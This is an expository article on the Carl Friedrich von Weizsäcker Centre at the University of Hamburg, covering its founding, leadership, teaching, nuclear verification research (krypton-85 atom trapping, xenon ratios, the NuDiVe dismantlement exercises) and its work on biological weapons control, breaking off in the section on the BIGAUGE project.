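# The Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker Centre (ZNF) in Hamburg: arms control, verification and military AI

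## Founding, leadership and teaching

The Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker Centre for Science and Peace Research is a research centre of the University of Hamburg that applies natural science, mainly physics and biology, to arms control. Its abbreviation, ZNF, comes from the German *Zentrum für Naturwissenschaft und Friedensforschung*. The centre opened in 2006 with a single professorship, the first in Germany for peace research in the natural sciences. The Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy (IFSH), a separate and older institute at the university, helped found the centre.

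Arms control means agreed limits on the development, possession or use of weapons, such as a cap on the number of warheads, a ban on nuclear tests or a ban on a whole class of weapons. Verification means checking, by measurement, inspection or data analysis, whether a state is complying with an agreement it signed. Some treaties have elaborate arrangements for verification, but the Biological Weapons Convention has none.

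Much of the difficulty comes from dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or technology can serve both civilian and hostile ends. *Zur Eröffnung des Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker-Zentrums für Naturwissenschaft und Friedensforschung*, Kalinowski and Spitzer's collection of speeches from the centre's opening, includes one by Ernst Ulrich von Weizsäcker, a scientist and politician and a son of the centre's namesake. He pointed out that a state can pass off research on biological weapons, and even parts of their development, as medicine, and that much medical research on microbes could easily become weapons research. An inspector therefore cannot establish a violation just by finding dangerous bacteria in a laboratory.

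### Why the centre bears Weizsäcker's name

Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker (1912–2007) was a physicist who later turned to philosophy. He studied in Berlin, Göttingen and Leipzig, where his teachers included Werner Heisenberg. From 1939 to 1942 he worked on the German uranium project, which the army's weapons office funded because it might lead to an atomic bomb. The Nazi leadership saw no prospect of quick success and paid the project little attention after 1942.

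Historians still dispute whether Weizsäcker and his colleagues wanted to build a bomb for Hitler's government. In its English biography of him, the ZNF writes that he realised only later how far he would have shared the responsibility for a bomb if the work had succeeded. In the blunter German version, it writes that he saw only in hindsight how close he had come to using his skills as a physicist to develop one. The ZNF treats the episode as the start of his later politics in both versions, without settling what he intended.

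A second shock came in March 1954, when the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. Its yield was about 15 million tonnes of TNT, roughly two and a half times what scientists had predicted. By the centre's account, Weizsäcker and the physicists around him now thought the destruction of the whole planet was a real danger and felt obliged to act. On 12 April 1957 he and 17 other nuclear scientists published the Göttingen Declaration, which called on West Germany to renounce nuclear weapons for its armed forces. The signatories also refused to work on such a programme, which gave the declaration practical weight because the government would have needed people with their skills.

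In the same year Weizsäcker took a chair of philosophy in Hamburg, where his lectures drew up to 1,800 listeners. He also led the founding of the Federation of German Scientists (VDW), whose stated purpose is to keep scientists aware of their responsibility for their work's effects on society. The ZNF claims to inherit this idea that physicists and biologists are responsible for how their discoveries are used as well as for whether they are correct.

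The centre's own pages give different dates and places for the founding of the VDW. The biography says Berlin in 1959, while the ZNF's general description of itself says the University of Hamburg in the mid-1960s. Jürgen Lüthje, the university's president, also gave 1959 in his speech at the opening, and that date fits better with a federation that grew out of the 1957 declaration. The later date may refer to the research office that Weizsäcker set up for the VDW in Hamburg.

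That office was the closest thing the ZNF had to a forerunner. Its staff studied the world food crisis and, in a large project that Weizsäcker ran with Horst Afheldt, the consequences of a nuclear war and how to prevent one. The resulting book, *Kriegsfolgen und Kriegsverhütung* (1971), became a classic of German peace research. The Hamburg government had wanted Weizsäcker to direct the IFSH, Lüthje recalled, but by the time the book appeared he had moved to Starnberg in Bavaria to head a new Max Planck Institute for the study of life in the scientific and technical world, taking some of the office's staff with him. The Max Planck Society closed that institute soon after he retired.

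### The endowed chair of 2006

A number of natural scientists entered German peace research in the second half of the 1980s, at first with money from the Volkswagen Foundation, but they had no professorship of their own. In the 1990s the physicist Werner Buckel tried and failed to find a donor for one. FONAS, the German association of natural scientists in peace research, took up the idea in a 1998 memorandum. The prospects improved only when the German Foundation for Peace Research (DSF) began work in 2001 with support from the federal research ministry. Its chairman, Dieter Lutz, championed the professorship but died before it was established.

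Lutz's successor, Volker Rittberger, explained the foundation's reasoning at the opening. The end of the Cold War had not led to determined cuts in nuclear, biological and chemical arsenals, and strategists were even discussing using small nuclear bombs against terrorists. New civilian technology was also passing quickly into warfare. The foundation wanted scientists to examine such technology early, judge which developments might undermine existing treaties, and propose timely limits, an approach that German peace researchers call preventive arms control.

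Universities had to compete for the money. The DSF knew that one professor could not cover so wide a field, and it hoped that applicants would build something larger around the post. Hamburg proposed to base the professor in an interdisciplinary centre that scientists from ten of its departments had been discussing with the IFSH since 2003. The physicist Hartwig Spitzer did much of the organising.

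The DSF paid 1.25 million euros over five years for the chair and its basic equipment, the largest single grant in its programme for building up the field. Hamburg agreed to provide premises and infrastructure at once and to take over the professorship after the five years. Lüthje called the grant both a gift and an obligation, and said the university's first obligation was to finance the post later.

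Martin Kalinowski, a nuclear physicist who had spent seven or eight years abroad, took up the chair on 1 March 2006, and the centre started work the same day. Speakers at the formal opening on 7 July included Egon Bahr, a former West German minister and former head of the IFSH, and Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who had grown up in Hamburg until his family had to leave Germany in the 1930s. Weizsäcker, who died in April 2007, had agreed to the use of his name.

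How many faculties stood behind the centre depends on what one counts. Kalinowski and Spitzer write in their foreword that all six faculties of the university supported it together with the IFSH. The list of founding members in the same volume has ten entries:

- the departments of biology, chemistry, earth sciences, computer science, mathematics and physics, all in the natural science faculty
- the department of philosophy and history, in the humanities faculty
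- the faculties of medicine, of law, and of economics and social sciences

That makes five faculties, with nobody from education or psychology. The two figures need not conflict, because the ten founders came from the university's 18 former departments, which it had only recently merged into six faculties, and a faculty could support the centre without having helped to start it.

The centre also took in the Research Group for Biological Weapons and Arms Control, led by Iris Hunger. The group had previously belonged to a Hamburg research unit on biotechnology, society and the environment, and it brought its own grants, including some from the MacArthur Foundation in the United States. One of its two doctoral students was Gunnar Jeremias, who now leads the centre's biological work. From its first months, the ZNF thus had both a nuclear programme, which Kalinowski brought with him, and a biological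 one, which came from Hunger's group.

### What the founders wanted

In *Ziele und Arbeitsweise des Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker-Zentrums für Naturwissenschaft und Friedensforschung*, Ulrike Beisiegel and Kalinowski set out the centre's aims. Beisiegel, a biochemist at the university hospital, had sat on the committee that chose the professor. She said the chair should make peace research a lasting part of the natural science faculty, connect that faculty with the others, and create a focus for training together with the IFSH. The committee had therefore wanted a good physicist with a convincing commitment to peace and sustainability who could also work across disciplines, bring on young researchers, advise politicians and speak to the press.

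According to Kalinowski, the founders had agreed on three broad themes: the dynamics of technology and armament, including verification; conflicts over resources; and the recovery of societies after war, especially its medical side. To choose projects within these themes, the centre asked whether a problem was urgent in practice, whether solving it required scientific expertise, and whether others were already working on it and sharing their results. Two problems met all three criteria at the start: the International Atomic Energy Agency's failure to detect secret nuclear weapons programmes, and the lack of verification for the ban on biological weapons.

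He tried to win over the science departments by finding new uses for skills the university already had. The first collaboration of this kind was with Hamburg's laser physicists, whose technique for trapping single atoms might help inspectors detect secret plutonium production. The centre could not have developed this technique alone.

A joint commission of the ten founding units and the IFSH, chaired by Spitzer, oversaw the centre. The board of directors had three members. The commission elected Beisiegel, and the IFSH named its new director, the political scientist Michael Brzoska. Kalinowski had a seat as holder of the professorship, which tied the scientific leadership to that post. In her speech, Beisiegel warned those responsible that success would also depend on whether they provided the basic conditions they had promised.

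### From Kalinowski to Kirchner, and the break of 2022

Gerald Kirchner became head of the centre in 2012, in its first change of leadership. According to the ZNF's profile *Prof. Dr. Gerald Kirchner*, he had taken his doctorate in reactor physics at Bremen and had run a department of the Federal Office for Radiation Protection since 2001. He had practical experience of radiation measurement, including the kind public authorities rely on after an accident. On 10 January 2013 the commission unanimously elected him chair of the board. Brzoska became managing director and Reinhard Lieberei deputy director.

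The ZNF's *Board of directors* page describes Kirchner at that time as a "replacement professor". At German universities, such a professor stands in for the regular holder of a chair, normally for a limited time. Kirchner stayed for ten years. He reached retirement at the beginning of 2020 and continued working while the university looked for a successor.

In his foreword to the ZNF's *Jahresbericht 2021 / 2022* (2022), the last report he wrote as head, Kirchner writes that the university decided to stop the search for his successor and first examine the opportunities and risks of repositioning the ZNF. He had by then led the centre for more than two years past his retirement, and he asked the university to release him at the end of the summer semester of 2022.

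He wrote that physics research at the centre would shrink massively for the foreseeable future. From the winter semester of 2022/23 the ZNF could offer far fewer courses, although they had been popular with physics and earth sciences students. He was most pained, he wrote, that in his last months he had to turn down every physics student who asked to write a bachelor's or master's thesis at the centre.

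This account comes from the man who was leaving, and he does not explain why the university thought a review necessary, but it is good evidence of the effects because he had to administer them himself. The timing looks odd because, according to the same report, the centre had played a central part in a Franco-German nuclear disarmament exercise that April, and its physicists had just improved the atom trap tenfold compared with the previous year. The programme therefore does not seem to have run out of ideas. The break exposed a weakness in the 2006 design, which had made the nuclear half of the centre depend on one professorship. The biological half could continue without a new professor because it had several externally funded projects, including a junior research group with nine scientific posts and funding until May 2023.

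### The centre since 2022

The staff list on the ZNF's website in late 2026 has ten names and includes neither a director nor Kirchner. His profile on the site still lists him as the centre's head, but it is out of date. The centre now consists of three research groups, each with its own head.

| Group | Head | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Interdisciplinary Research Group for the Analysis of Biological Risks (INFABRI) | Gunnar Jeremias | Biological risks, from epidemics to attacks |
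| Hamburg Nuclear Disarmament Laboratory (HaNDL) | Moritz Kütt | Technical means of eliminating nuclear weapons programmes |
| Geographies of Conflict, Peace and Security | Benno Fladvad | Climate, environment and conflict |

The centre set up INFABRI, the oldest of them, in 2017. It combines microbiologists, epidemiologists, mathematicians and computer scientists with sociologists and political scientists. Jeremias, a ZNF postdoctoral fellow who heads the group, links it to the biological weapons group of 2006.

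Fladvad came next and has held a junior professorship in "Natural Science Peace Research with a Focus on Climate and Security" in the university's Department of Earth System Sciences since May 2023. He said in an interview with the University of Hamburg that summer that, despite the title, he had trained as a social scientist and could not call himself a natural scientist in his methods. He works with interviews, observation and documents. One of his cases is La Guajira in Colombia, where wind farms for green hydrogen threaten to bring the same evictions and disputes over land and water as coal mining did. His group also studies nuclear justice, which concerns the people harmed by nuclear weapons and their production. This research takes up the founders' second theme, conflicts over resources, but it could not replace the physics research that had stopped in 2022.

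Kütt's appointment as an associate professor at the University of Hamburg in 2025 brought physics back. He holds a doctorate in the subject from Darmstadt, spent two years at Princeton and had been a senior researcher at the IFSH since 2019. The Hamburg Nuclear Disarmament Laboratory opened on 1 July 2025, almost three years after Kirchner left. Kütt gave his inaugural lecture in April 2026.

His laboratory belongs to the physics department, however, and Fladvad's group to the earth sciences. Neither man is on the centre's staff list, and the university's profiles of them do not attach Weizsäcker's name to either post. The ZNF was built around a single chair in 2006, but now looks more like an umbrella for groups based mainly elsewhere, with INFABRI as the exception. In one respect this is closer to the founders' first aim, since peace research now has a professor in the physics department.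 It also makes the centre less dependent on any one appointment, though it leaves open who speaks for the centre.

### Teaching

Kalinowski planned the teaching for two audiences. The first was students on the master's programme in peace and security studies, which the IFSH organises. The ZNF took charge of the programme's scientific part. Few of the students had a background in science, so the courses had to explain weapons and verification to political scientists and lawyers. Social science and humanities students from elsewhere in the university could also attend. The programme's few natural scientists could write a thesis in their own subject under the centre's supervision.

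The ZNF also taught students of the natural sciences, who could take peace research as an elective or a minor subject. The centre began in the summer of 2006 with a well-attended lecture course on science, peace research and international security. Part of the aim was for these students to think about the responsibility of scientists during their training, as Weizsäcker and the VDW had urged.

This grew into a regular module, Science and Peace Research. Psychologists, theologians and philosophers helped to run a second strand, *Friedensbildung* (peacebuilding), and political scientists, physicians and literary scholars lectured in it. It offered students a certificate and the public a series of lectures on peace. The centre and the IFSH also held a yearly workshop for Hamburg's peace researchers, "Ways Out of Violence". The seventh took place in February 2016.

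Students took part in the centre's research through their theses. Kirchner's last report lists two doctoral and two master's theses on the atom trap, and two master's theses and a bachelor's thesis on the verification of disarmament. A biology student wrote another bachelor's thesis on measures against the spread of deserts in Tunisia. That is a considerable number for a centre of this size, so the university gave up a lot when the centre began to turn physics students away.

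It is hard to establish how much of the programme survives. An older version of the ZNF's home page, last updated in May 2025, had a student menu listing current courses, the module, peacebuilding, theses and internships. The site map of late 2026 has no such menu. Its absence does not prove that the courses have ended, because the ZNF announced in its *News* on 2 May 2025 that its website was under construction and that some information might be missing. But the newer site does not advertise the module, the certificate or the public lectures, and Kirchner had already announced deep cuts in 2022.

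The better-documented teaching now takes place in the departments. The University of Hamburg's *Prof. Dr. Benno Fladvad* page lists an advanced seminar on environmental security in the winter of 2023/24, a course with Kütt a year later, and seminars in human geography up to the winter of 2025/26. When he arrived, Fladvad also planned courses for the master's programme in peace and security studies, for which Kalinowski had designed the centre's first teaching.

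## Verifying nuclear agreements by measurement

Most of the physics students who wrote theses at the ZNF studied what an outsider can learn about a state's nuclear activities by measuring radiation or traces of gas in the air. The centre applied this research to secret plutonium production, nuclear tests and the dismantling of warheads. Gases drift across borders, so a monitoring station can detect signs of plutonium production or a test from far away. To verify that a state has dismantled a warhead, inspectors have to enter its most secret buildings.

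### Krypton-85 and secret plutonium production

The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows states without nuclear weapons to run civil nuclear programmes under International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) supervision. ZNF's *Krypton-85 for the detection of plutonium production* notes that the treaty did not provide for extensive searches for secret activities, a gap that became clear only when Iraq's weapons programme was discovered. Additional protocols have since given the agency wider powers. In his Hamburg doctoral thesis, *Möglichkeiten und Grenzen einer 2D-Magnetooptischen Falle mit optischer Anregung*, Sieveke (2021) argues that inspectors still cannot detect violations at undeclared sites. A small plant for separating plutonium could pass for an ordinary factory.

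To make plutonium, a state irradiates uranium-238 with neutrons in a reactor. The neutrons also split some of the nuclei, and one of the more common products is krypton-85, a radioactive gas. It stays in the fuel until reprocessing, when workers dissolve the fuel to extract the plutonium. Krypton hardly reacts with anything, so most of it passes through filters into the air. Its half-life of 10.8 years makes it well suited to detecting reprocessing, because little of it decays while the fuel cools beforehand, yet it decays fast enough to keep old emissions from building up without limit.

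There is still a background, mostly from civil reprocessing. Sieveke puts it at about 1.5 becquerels (decays per second) per cubic metre of air, and rising. Laboratories normally measure krypton-85 by counting its decays, which takes about ten cubic metres of air per sample. A short calculation shows why they need so much. The number of atoms equals the activity times the half-life in seconds, divided by the natural logarithm of 2:

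1.5 × 3.4 × 10⁸ / 0.693 ≈ 7.4 × 10⁸ atoms per cubic metre

A litre of air contains about 740,000 atoms of krypton-85, but only about 130 of them decay in a day. An instrument that counts the atoms rather than their decays can work with a few litres of air.

Atom Trap Trace Analysis, first developed at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, is such a method. The ZNF planned the whole chain, from the air sample to the count:

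1. **Sampling.** A device collects air every three hours. The centre intended it to run alongside a station, operated with the Federal Office for Radiation Protection, that took weekly samples. A week's air may have come from many directions, so shorter samples make it easier to trace a source.
2. **Gas separation.** An automatic system extracts the krypton from up to five litres of air. Hebel (2018) wrote his doctoral thesis on the treatment of such small samples.
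3. **Excitation.** No suitable laser exists for trapping krypton in its normal state. The physicists first raise the atoms to a long-lived excited state, called metastable, with ultraviolet light from a lamp and infrared light from a laser.
4. **Slowing.** A second laser shines against the beam of atoms. Each photon slows a krypton-85 atom by only about one centimetre per second, so an atom must absorb tens of thousands of them. Each isotope absorbs light at a slightly different frequency, which allows the operator to tune the laser to one isotope and leave the others alone.
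5. **Trapping and counting.** Laser beams from six directions and a magnetic field hold the slowed atoms in place. They glow in the laser light, and a detector registers them one by one. Comparison with a common krypton isotope then gives the concentration.

The ZNF's own contribution was to the third step. Other laboratories excited the atoms in an electrically heated gas, or plasma. *A novel vacuum ultra violet lamp for metastable rare gas experiments* (2011), by Heiner Daerr and colleagues in Hamburg, reports that a plasma excites only about one atom in 10,000, needs a minimum gas pressure and therefore a minimum sample, and produces ions that contaminate later measurements. *All-optical production and trapping of metastable noble gas atoms* (2014), by Kohler, Daerr and colleagues, adds that operators had to clean such a machine for 36 hours between samples, which limited it to about 120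 samples a year. The Hamburg group excited the atoms with light alone and succeeded in counting single atoms of krypton-84 and krypton-83. Both isotopes are stable and common, however, and krypton-84 makes up more than half of atmospheric krypton.

Sieveke found the apparatus several orders of magnitude too inefficient to detect the rare isotopes in an acceptable time. The group had already begun to rebuild it. According to the ZNF's *Jahresbericht 2019*, the new design excited the atoms in a narrow beam and then slowed them in a magnetic device called a Zeeman slower. In its report for 2021 and 2022, the ZNF gave a flux of well over 10⁹ slowed krypton-84 atoms per second, ten times the previous year's figure, sustained for more than ten days. It expected the finished system to take measurements in about a tenth of the time conventional machines need.

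This was far from a usable instrument. Suppose a plume from a secret plant raises the krypton-85 level by 5 per cent, from 1.5 to about 1.58 becquerels per cubic metre. Random counts fluctuate by roughly their square root, so a count of 3,600 atoms fluctuates by about 60, or 1.7 per cent, and a 5 per cent rise would be three times that. Woelk (2022), in *Erzeugung und Monte-Carlo-Simulation von intensiven, rein optisch angeregten metastabilen Krypton-Atomstrahlen*, puts the share of krypton-85 at about two atoms in 10¹¹. At that share, a flux of 10⁹ krypton-84 atoms per second comes with about 126 krypton-85 atoms an hour. Even a trap that caught them all would need more than a day to reach 3,600. Woelk predicted that better vacuum and optics could increase the flux of his setup a hundredfold, which would cut the time to about 17 minutes.

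The 2022 result was therefore a step towards measuring samples, but the group had not yet measured any with the new apparatus. It was still preparing the trap's lasers and the pumps that recirculate the gas when the physics research shrank that year. The ZNF now lists the work among its former projects. It has not said what became of the apparatus, and Moritz Kütt's new laboratory has not included atom trapping among the methods it has announced.

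A group in Hefei, China, had already shown that the idea itself was sound. In *Optical Excitation and Trapping of 81Kr*, Wang, Ritterbusch and colleagues (2021) describe using a lamp and a laser to load about 26,000 krypton-85 atoms an hour from atmospheric krypton. At that rate, the count in the example would take about eight minutes. Contamination was roughly a hundred times lower than with a plasma. The researchers cite the Hamburg lamp and the Hamburg trap as earlier steps.

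An accurate krypton-85 measurement would not be enough to identify a secret plant, because a rise in the gas may come from a civil reprocessing plant. Analysts must also know the legal emissions and use weather models to trace the air back to its origin. *Simulation of atmospheric krypton-85 transport* (Roß, 2010), a Hamburg thesis that Kalinowski co-examined, addressed this problem. The centre also ran simulations with meteorologists in Vienna. Its researchers expected that an instrument alone would not convince the IAEA. They also considered it legally and politically unresolved what should happen if their own analysis pointed to a real, unknown source.

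### Xenon isotopes and the test ban

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) relies on a worldwide network of stations. Seismic and sound measurements can reveal an explosion but cannot prove that it was nuclear. Radioactive xenon can provide that proof, because fission produces it and some may seep out of the ground even after an underground test. nonproliferation.eu's *Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker Centre for Science and Peace Research* lists radioactive xenon and krypton-85 among the subjects of the centre's nuclear group. In 2006 Kalinowski and Christoph Pistner published a paper on the isotopic signature of xenon from light water reactors, the most common type of power reactor.

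Reactors and factories for medical isotopes also release xenon, so its presence alone proves little. Analysts compare four forms: xenon-135 (half-life about 9 hours), xenon-133m (2.2 days), xenon-133 (5.2 days) and xenon-131m (12 days). The "m" marks a nucleus in an excited state.

In an explosion, all the fission takes place within about a millionth of a second, and the short-lived forms of xenon start out abundant relative to the long-lived ones. In a power reactor, which runs for months, xenon-135 soon levels off because the atoms decay or absorb neutrons as fast as fission replaces them, while xenon-131m keeps accumulating for weeks. High ratios of xenon-135 to xenon-133 and of xenon-133m to xenon-131m therefore point to an explosion. Analysts plot one ratio against the other. Both ratios fall as the cloud ages, but clouds from explosions and from reactors follow roughly parallel tracks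 on the plot, so analysts may be able to tell them apart even without knowing the time of release.

The method works best when a station detects all four forms, but often it cannot. After five days, xenon-135 has fallen to about one nine-thousandth of its original amount, while about half of the xenon-133 is left. If a station detects only xenon-133, there is no ratio to calculate. Medical isotope plants irradiate uranium for days rather than months and dissolve it soon afterwards, so their xenon is young and can resemble that of a bomb. Xenon from a reactor that has just started up with fresh fuel can also resemble that of a bomb. An underground test can also give misleading ratios, because much of the xenon forms only later, from the decay of radioactive iodine, and the mixture changes if the gas escapes before the iodine has decayed.

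For these reasons analysts combine the ratios with other evidence. *The National Data Centre Preparedness Exercise NPE 2019* (Ross, Gestermann and colleagues, 2020) describes an exercise in which participants received simulated readings of particles and noble gases. They had to check whether the readings fitted a fictitious state's announcement and then search for seismic or sound signals in the region the gases might have come from. The ZNF did not run this exercise, and by 2019 Kalinowski was working for the test-ban organisation in Vienna.

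Atom trapping may also prove useful here. In *A VUV light source for enhanced production of metastable krypton and xenon*, Stollenwerk, Bailey and colleagues (2024) found at Argonne that a lamp outperformed a plasma over a wide range of gas flows. They expect the technique to make radioactive xenon detectable in an atom trap.

### Inspecting the dismantlement of a warhead

A state that takes a warhead apart has reason to keep inspectors at a distance, because the design is a military secret and could help another country build a bomb. A detailed gamma-ray measurement alone can reveal what kind of plutonium a warhead contains. Inspectors must therefore work without seeing the parts or, in many cases, the raw data, and still confirm that no plutonium or enriched uranium has disappeared.

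The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV) develops procedures for verifying nuclear disarmament. The ZNF's *Abrüstungsverifikation* puts the number of participating states at 25. The German Foreign Office nominated three experts in 2015, including Kirchner of the ZNF and Irmgard Niemeyer of Forschungszentrum Jülich, a large research centre in western Germany. Their two institutions developed the NuDiVe (Nuclear Disarmament Verification) exercise with the French and German governments.

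Its organisers chose the moment of dismantlement because, as one of them explained in NTI's *Risky Business*, the chain of custody must then break for a time. This is the continuous record of where the warhead and its parts are. Inspectors can follow a sealed container, but they cannot watch the host open it and remove the contents.

The first round took place at Jülich from 23 to 27 September 2019, with more than 30 scientists and diplomats. Niemeyer, Geisel-Brinck and colleagues (2020) report that people from 11 countries played inspectors, hosts and evaluators. The ZNF called the exercise a great success. The evaluators, however, had asked for more flexible procedures, and the organisers also wanted better instruments. The second round, from 4 to 8 April 2022, differed in several ways:

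| | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional host state | Urania | Ipindovia, with the same arsenal |
| Stage in the treaty | One of the first inspections | A later inspection, with cameras and some seals already in place |
| Search for hidden gamma sources | Handheld detector along walls and floor | Gamma camera |
| Check that a container still holds the same item | No radiation template | Radiation template |
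| Seal on the nuclear material | Adhesive seal | Electronic seal with a fibre-optic loop |
| Protection of transferred data | No digital fingerprints | Digital fingerprints of files |

The University of Hamburg's *Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise* describes the inspection. The mock warhead was a container with radioactive californium and barium, which together imitated about 50 grams of plutonium. The inspectors were not allowed to operate the equipment in the secure area, so they directed members of the host team to operate it for them.

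The inspectors first used a neutron detector and the gamma camera to make sure that the dismantlement room held no hidden nuclear material. The hosts then brought in the container, and an American device called TRIS compared its radiation with a stored template. The device showed only whether the two matched, so the measurement itself stayed secret. After the notional dismantlement, the inspectors were to seal every container immediately. Empty containers left through a portal monitor, a gate with radiation detectors that could find 50 grams or more of plutonium with little or no shielding. TRIS made a new template of the removed nuclear material, and the inspectors checked the room again the next day. Five cameras filmed the rooms and one another.

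The plan broke down when the nuclear material had to be sealed. The hosts wrongly believed that the only computer for the electronic seal was in the equipment room, and proposed taking the container there. One inspector agreed without asking his team leader. Nobody had searched that room for hidden material or exits. According to the inspectors' report in the University of Hamburg's *Supplement to the Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise*, the unsealed container stood alone for a while, and a host later leaned over it while the inspector was busy with the seal. The only camera with a view of it then went blank for more than 20 minutes. The first sealing terminal also failed, and the hosts replaced it with an unauthenticated one. The evaluators pointed out that malicious code could by then have reached the seal, an example of how hard it is to verify software.

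On the last day, the inspectors said they could not confirm the dismantlement. The hosts replied that no material could have gone missing. This may have been true, but inspectors need evidence that does not depend on the host's word.

Kirchner nevertheless wrote in his last annual report that the exercise had shown that inspectors could verify a dismantlement while protecting secrets. He had used almost the same sentence about the first round, and it describes that 2019 exercise better. The 2022 record supports the narrower conclusion that the inspectors recognised a serious gap in their evidence and refused to certify the result, as real inspectors should. The evaluators blamed much of the trouble on poor preparation, since the pandemic had prevented the teams from meeting beforehand. They recommended that inspectors always work in pairs and that a controller step in when players depart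 from the agreed procedure.

The exercise had limits that better discipline would not remove. A real warhead contains kilograms of nuclear material surrounded by high explosives. The organisers assumed the hosts had already removed the explosives. The inspectors also started from an item that the host had declared to be a warhead. A template shows that an object is still the same one, but if the object was a fake from the start, it would pass every later check. The evaluators thought gaps in the supervision of TRIS were potentially worse than the loss of one container, since a compromised device could let a state fake all its future disarmament.

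Other exercises filled some of these gaps. In late 2019 ten teams measured fuel containing real plutonium at the Belgian nuclear research centre in Mol. Kirchner and his ZNF colleague Manuel Kreutle helped write *A measurement campaign in support of technologies for disarmament* (2021), which describes the work. The *Menzingen Verification Experiment Report* (2023), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), covers how inspectors can confirm that a military site, in this case a Swiss one, holds no nuclear weapons.

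### Simulated shielding and virtual inspections

A portal monitor that finds 50 grams of bare plutonium may miss the same amount behind shielding. ZNF students studied this with Geant4, a program from the European particle physics laboratory CERN that simulates individual particles moving through matter. Plutonium emits both neutrons and gamma rays, so a cheat has to hide both. Light materials rich in hydrogen slow neutrons well, while heavy metals such as lead absorb gamma rays. The students therefore examined how well combinations of these materials could hide small amounts of plutonium in waste containers leaving a dismantlement site.

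Later work at the ZNF simulated how the position and composition of a room's walls affected neutron measurements. Concrete walls scatter neutrons back towards the detector, so the same source can give a different reading in another room or another position. An inspector who ignored this might mistake scattered neutrons for a sign of hidden material, or set the alarm threshold too high and fail to detect it.

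NuDiVe-VR, a virtual-reality version of the exercise, also uses these calculations. The centre developed it with the Hamburg University of Applied Sciences and funding from the Foreign Office. Participants can take different roles over the internet and practise with simulated cameras, handheld detectors and portal monitors. Delegates to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference tried it in August 2022. Much of that year's failure came from poor preparation, so low-cost rehearsal may be its most useful feature. However, a simulated camera will freeze unexpectedly only if someone has programmed the fault.

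### New methods at HaNDL

Kütt's laboratory, HaNDL, continues the work on warheads with a wider range of methods. For his doctorate at Darmstadt, he used Geant4 to model neutron measurements for arms control. While at the IFSH, he wrote with Alexander Glaser about trusted electronics for disarmament verification. A lack of this kind of equipment caused trouble at Jülich. Kütt wants his research to help states without nuclear weapons participate effectively in disarmament.

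HaNDL plans to use muons, particles that cosmic rays create in the upper atmosphere and that can pass through thick walls. Dense metals such as uranium and plutonium stop more muons than lighter materials do, so detectors can map the contents of a closed container without an artificial source of radiation. The laboratory also plans to look for neutrons that appear at the same moment as a muon, because they may indicate that the muon has struck nuclear material.

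In active neutron interrogation, researchers direct neutrons at an object and measure those that come back. This is most useful for highly enriched uranium, which emits so few neutrons of its own that it is easy to miss with a passive detector. Gamma spectroscopy identifies isotopes by the energy of their radiation. Where a nucleus emits two gamma rays almost at once, researchers can look for such pairs and exclude much of the background. The remaining methods are virtual reality and measurements of environmental radiation, which relate to the legacy of past weapons programmes.

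This work is still largely at the planning stage. HaNDL says it aims to establish these methods as capabilities. It describes several of its projects as planned and hopes to start many of them soon.

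## Biological weapons control and AI in biotechnology

The ZNF's biologists work on the Biological Weapons Convention, which is even harder to verify than the nuclear treaties. A state that makes plutonium needs a reactor, and inspectors can measure how much material goes in and comes out. They can't account for bacteria and viruses this way because these multiply, so a state could destroy its stock before inspectors arrived and later regrow it from a small sample.

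The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) came into force in 1975 and has 189 member states. It bans biological agents and toxins in types and quantities that protective or peaceful purposes do not justify, so legality depends on purpose. The microbes, equipment and skills in a laboratory do not reveal that purpose, because they can serve both peaceful and military ends (dual use).

Harald König and Arnold Sauter report in *Biotechnologie und künstliche Intelligenz* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026) that the lack of a binding verification system is considered the greatest weakness of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Non-Proliferation Treaty both have such a system. BWC members have tried and failed to agree on compulsory declarations and short-notice inspections, partly because of doubts that inspections could work in biology and fears that they would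 help industrial spies.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but secretly continued a weapons programme that employed about 60,000 people and lasted until the early 1990s. In 2025 the US State Department concluded that Russia and North Korea had active offensive programmes. König and Sauter point out that nobody can check such claims independently and reliably.

### Working from public records

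Without inspectors, outsiders have to rely on what states publish and on traces of their activities in public records. The BWC encourages its members to submit yearly declarations, called confidence-building measures, on matters such as high-security laboratories, biodefence research and vaccine plants. Gunnar Jeremias's group at the ZNF, INFABRI, has collected the public declarations in a yearly reader. Researchers can then compare a country's declaration with its earlier ones or with its scientists' publications.

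The group also uses trade data. If a country imports far more equipment for growing microbes than its declared industry seems to need, other states have a reason to ask questions. The imports do not prove that it has a weapons programme, because it may be building a vaccine industry, and customs categories are often too broad to show what a machine can do. Trade data is more useful for making a secret programme harder to hide, since a government that leaves the programme out of its declaration must still make the declaration agree with many records it does not control.

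ZNF's *Current Projects* describes the VERIBIO project as rethinking ways to verify compliance with the BWC. Jeremias (2023), in *Abschlussbericht der BMBF Nachwuchsgruppe BIGAUGE*, lists it as an application to a federal programme for junior research groups in arms control. The subject is timely because the treaty's members set up a working group in 2022 to discuss, among other things, how they might check compliance.

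The ZNF also belongs to CBWnet, a four-year federal project on the norms against biological and chemical weapons. Its partners are the IFSH's Berlin office, the University of Giessen and the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF).

### BIGAUGE and its outbreak models

INFABRI's first large project, BIGAUGE, ran from June 2017 to April 2023, including a one-year extension. The name is a German abbreviation for "Biological threats: analysis and integrated assessment of risks". The federal research ministry approved about 3.07 million euros, and the group spent 2.95 million.

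According to ZNF's *Biological Threats*, the researchers wanted to develop software that would help authorities assess an unusual outbreak of any origin and decide how to respond. They also asked how the social damage changes when people learn that an outbreak has no natural cause. The associated partners included the federal civil protection office and Germany's public health institute, the Robert Koch Institute (RKI).

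A single tool for natural outbreaks, accidents and attacks proved unachievable. Jeremias reached the same view after a workshop on a similar idea at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute in January 2023. He does not explain the failure in detail, but some of the necessary data were probably missing. Epidemiologists have data on how a disease spreads, which is much the same whatever started it. But the chance that someone will start an outbreak on purpose depends on motives and secrets, for which there are no comparable data.

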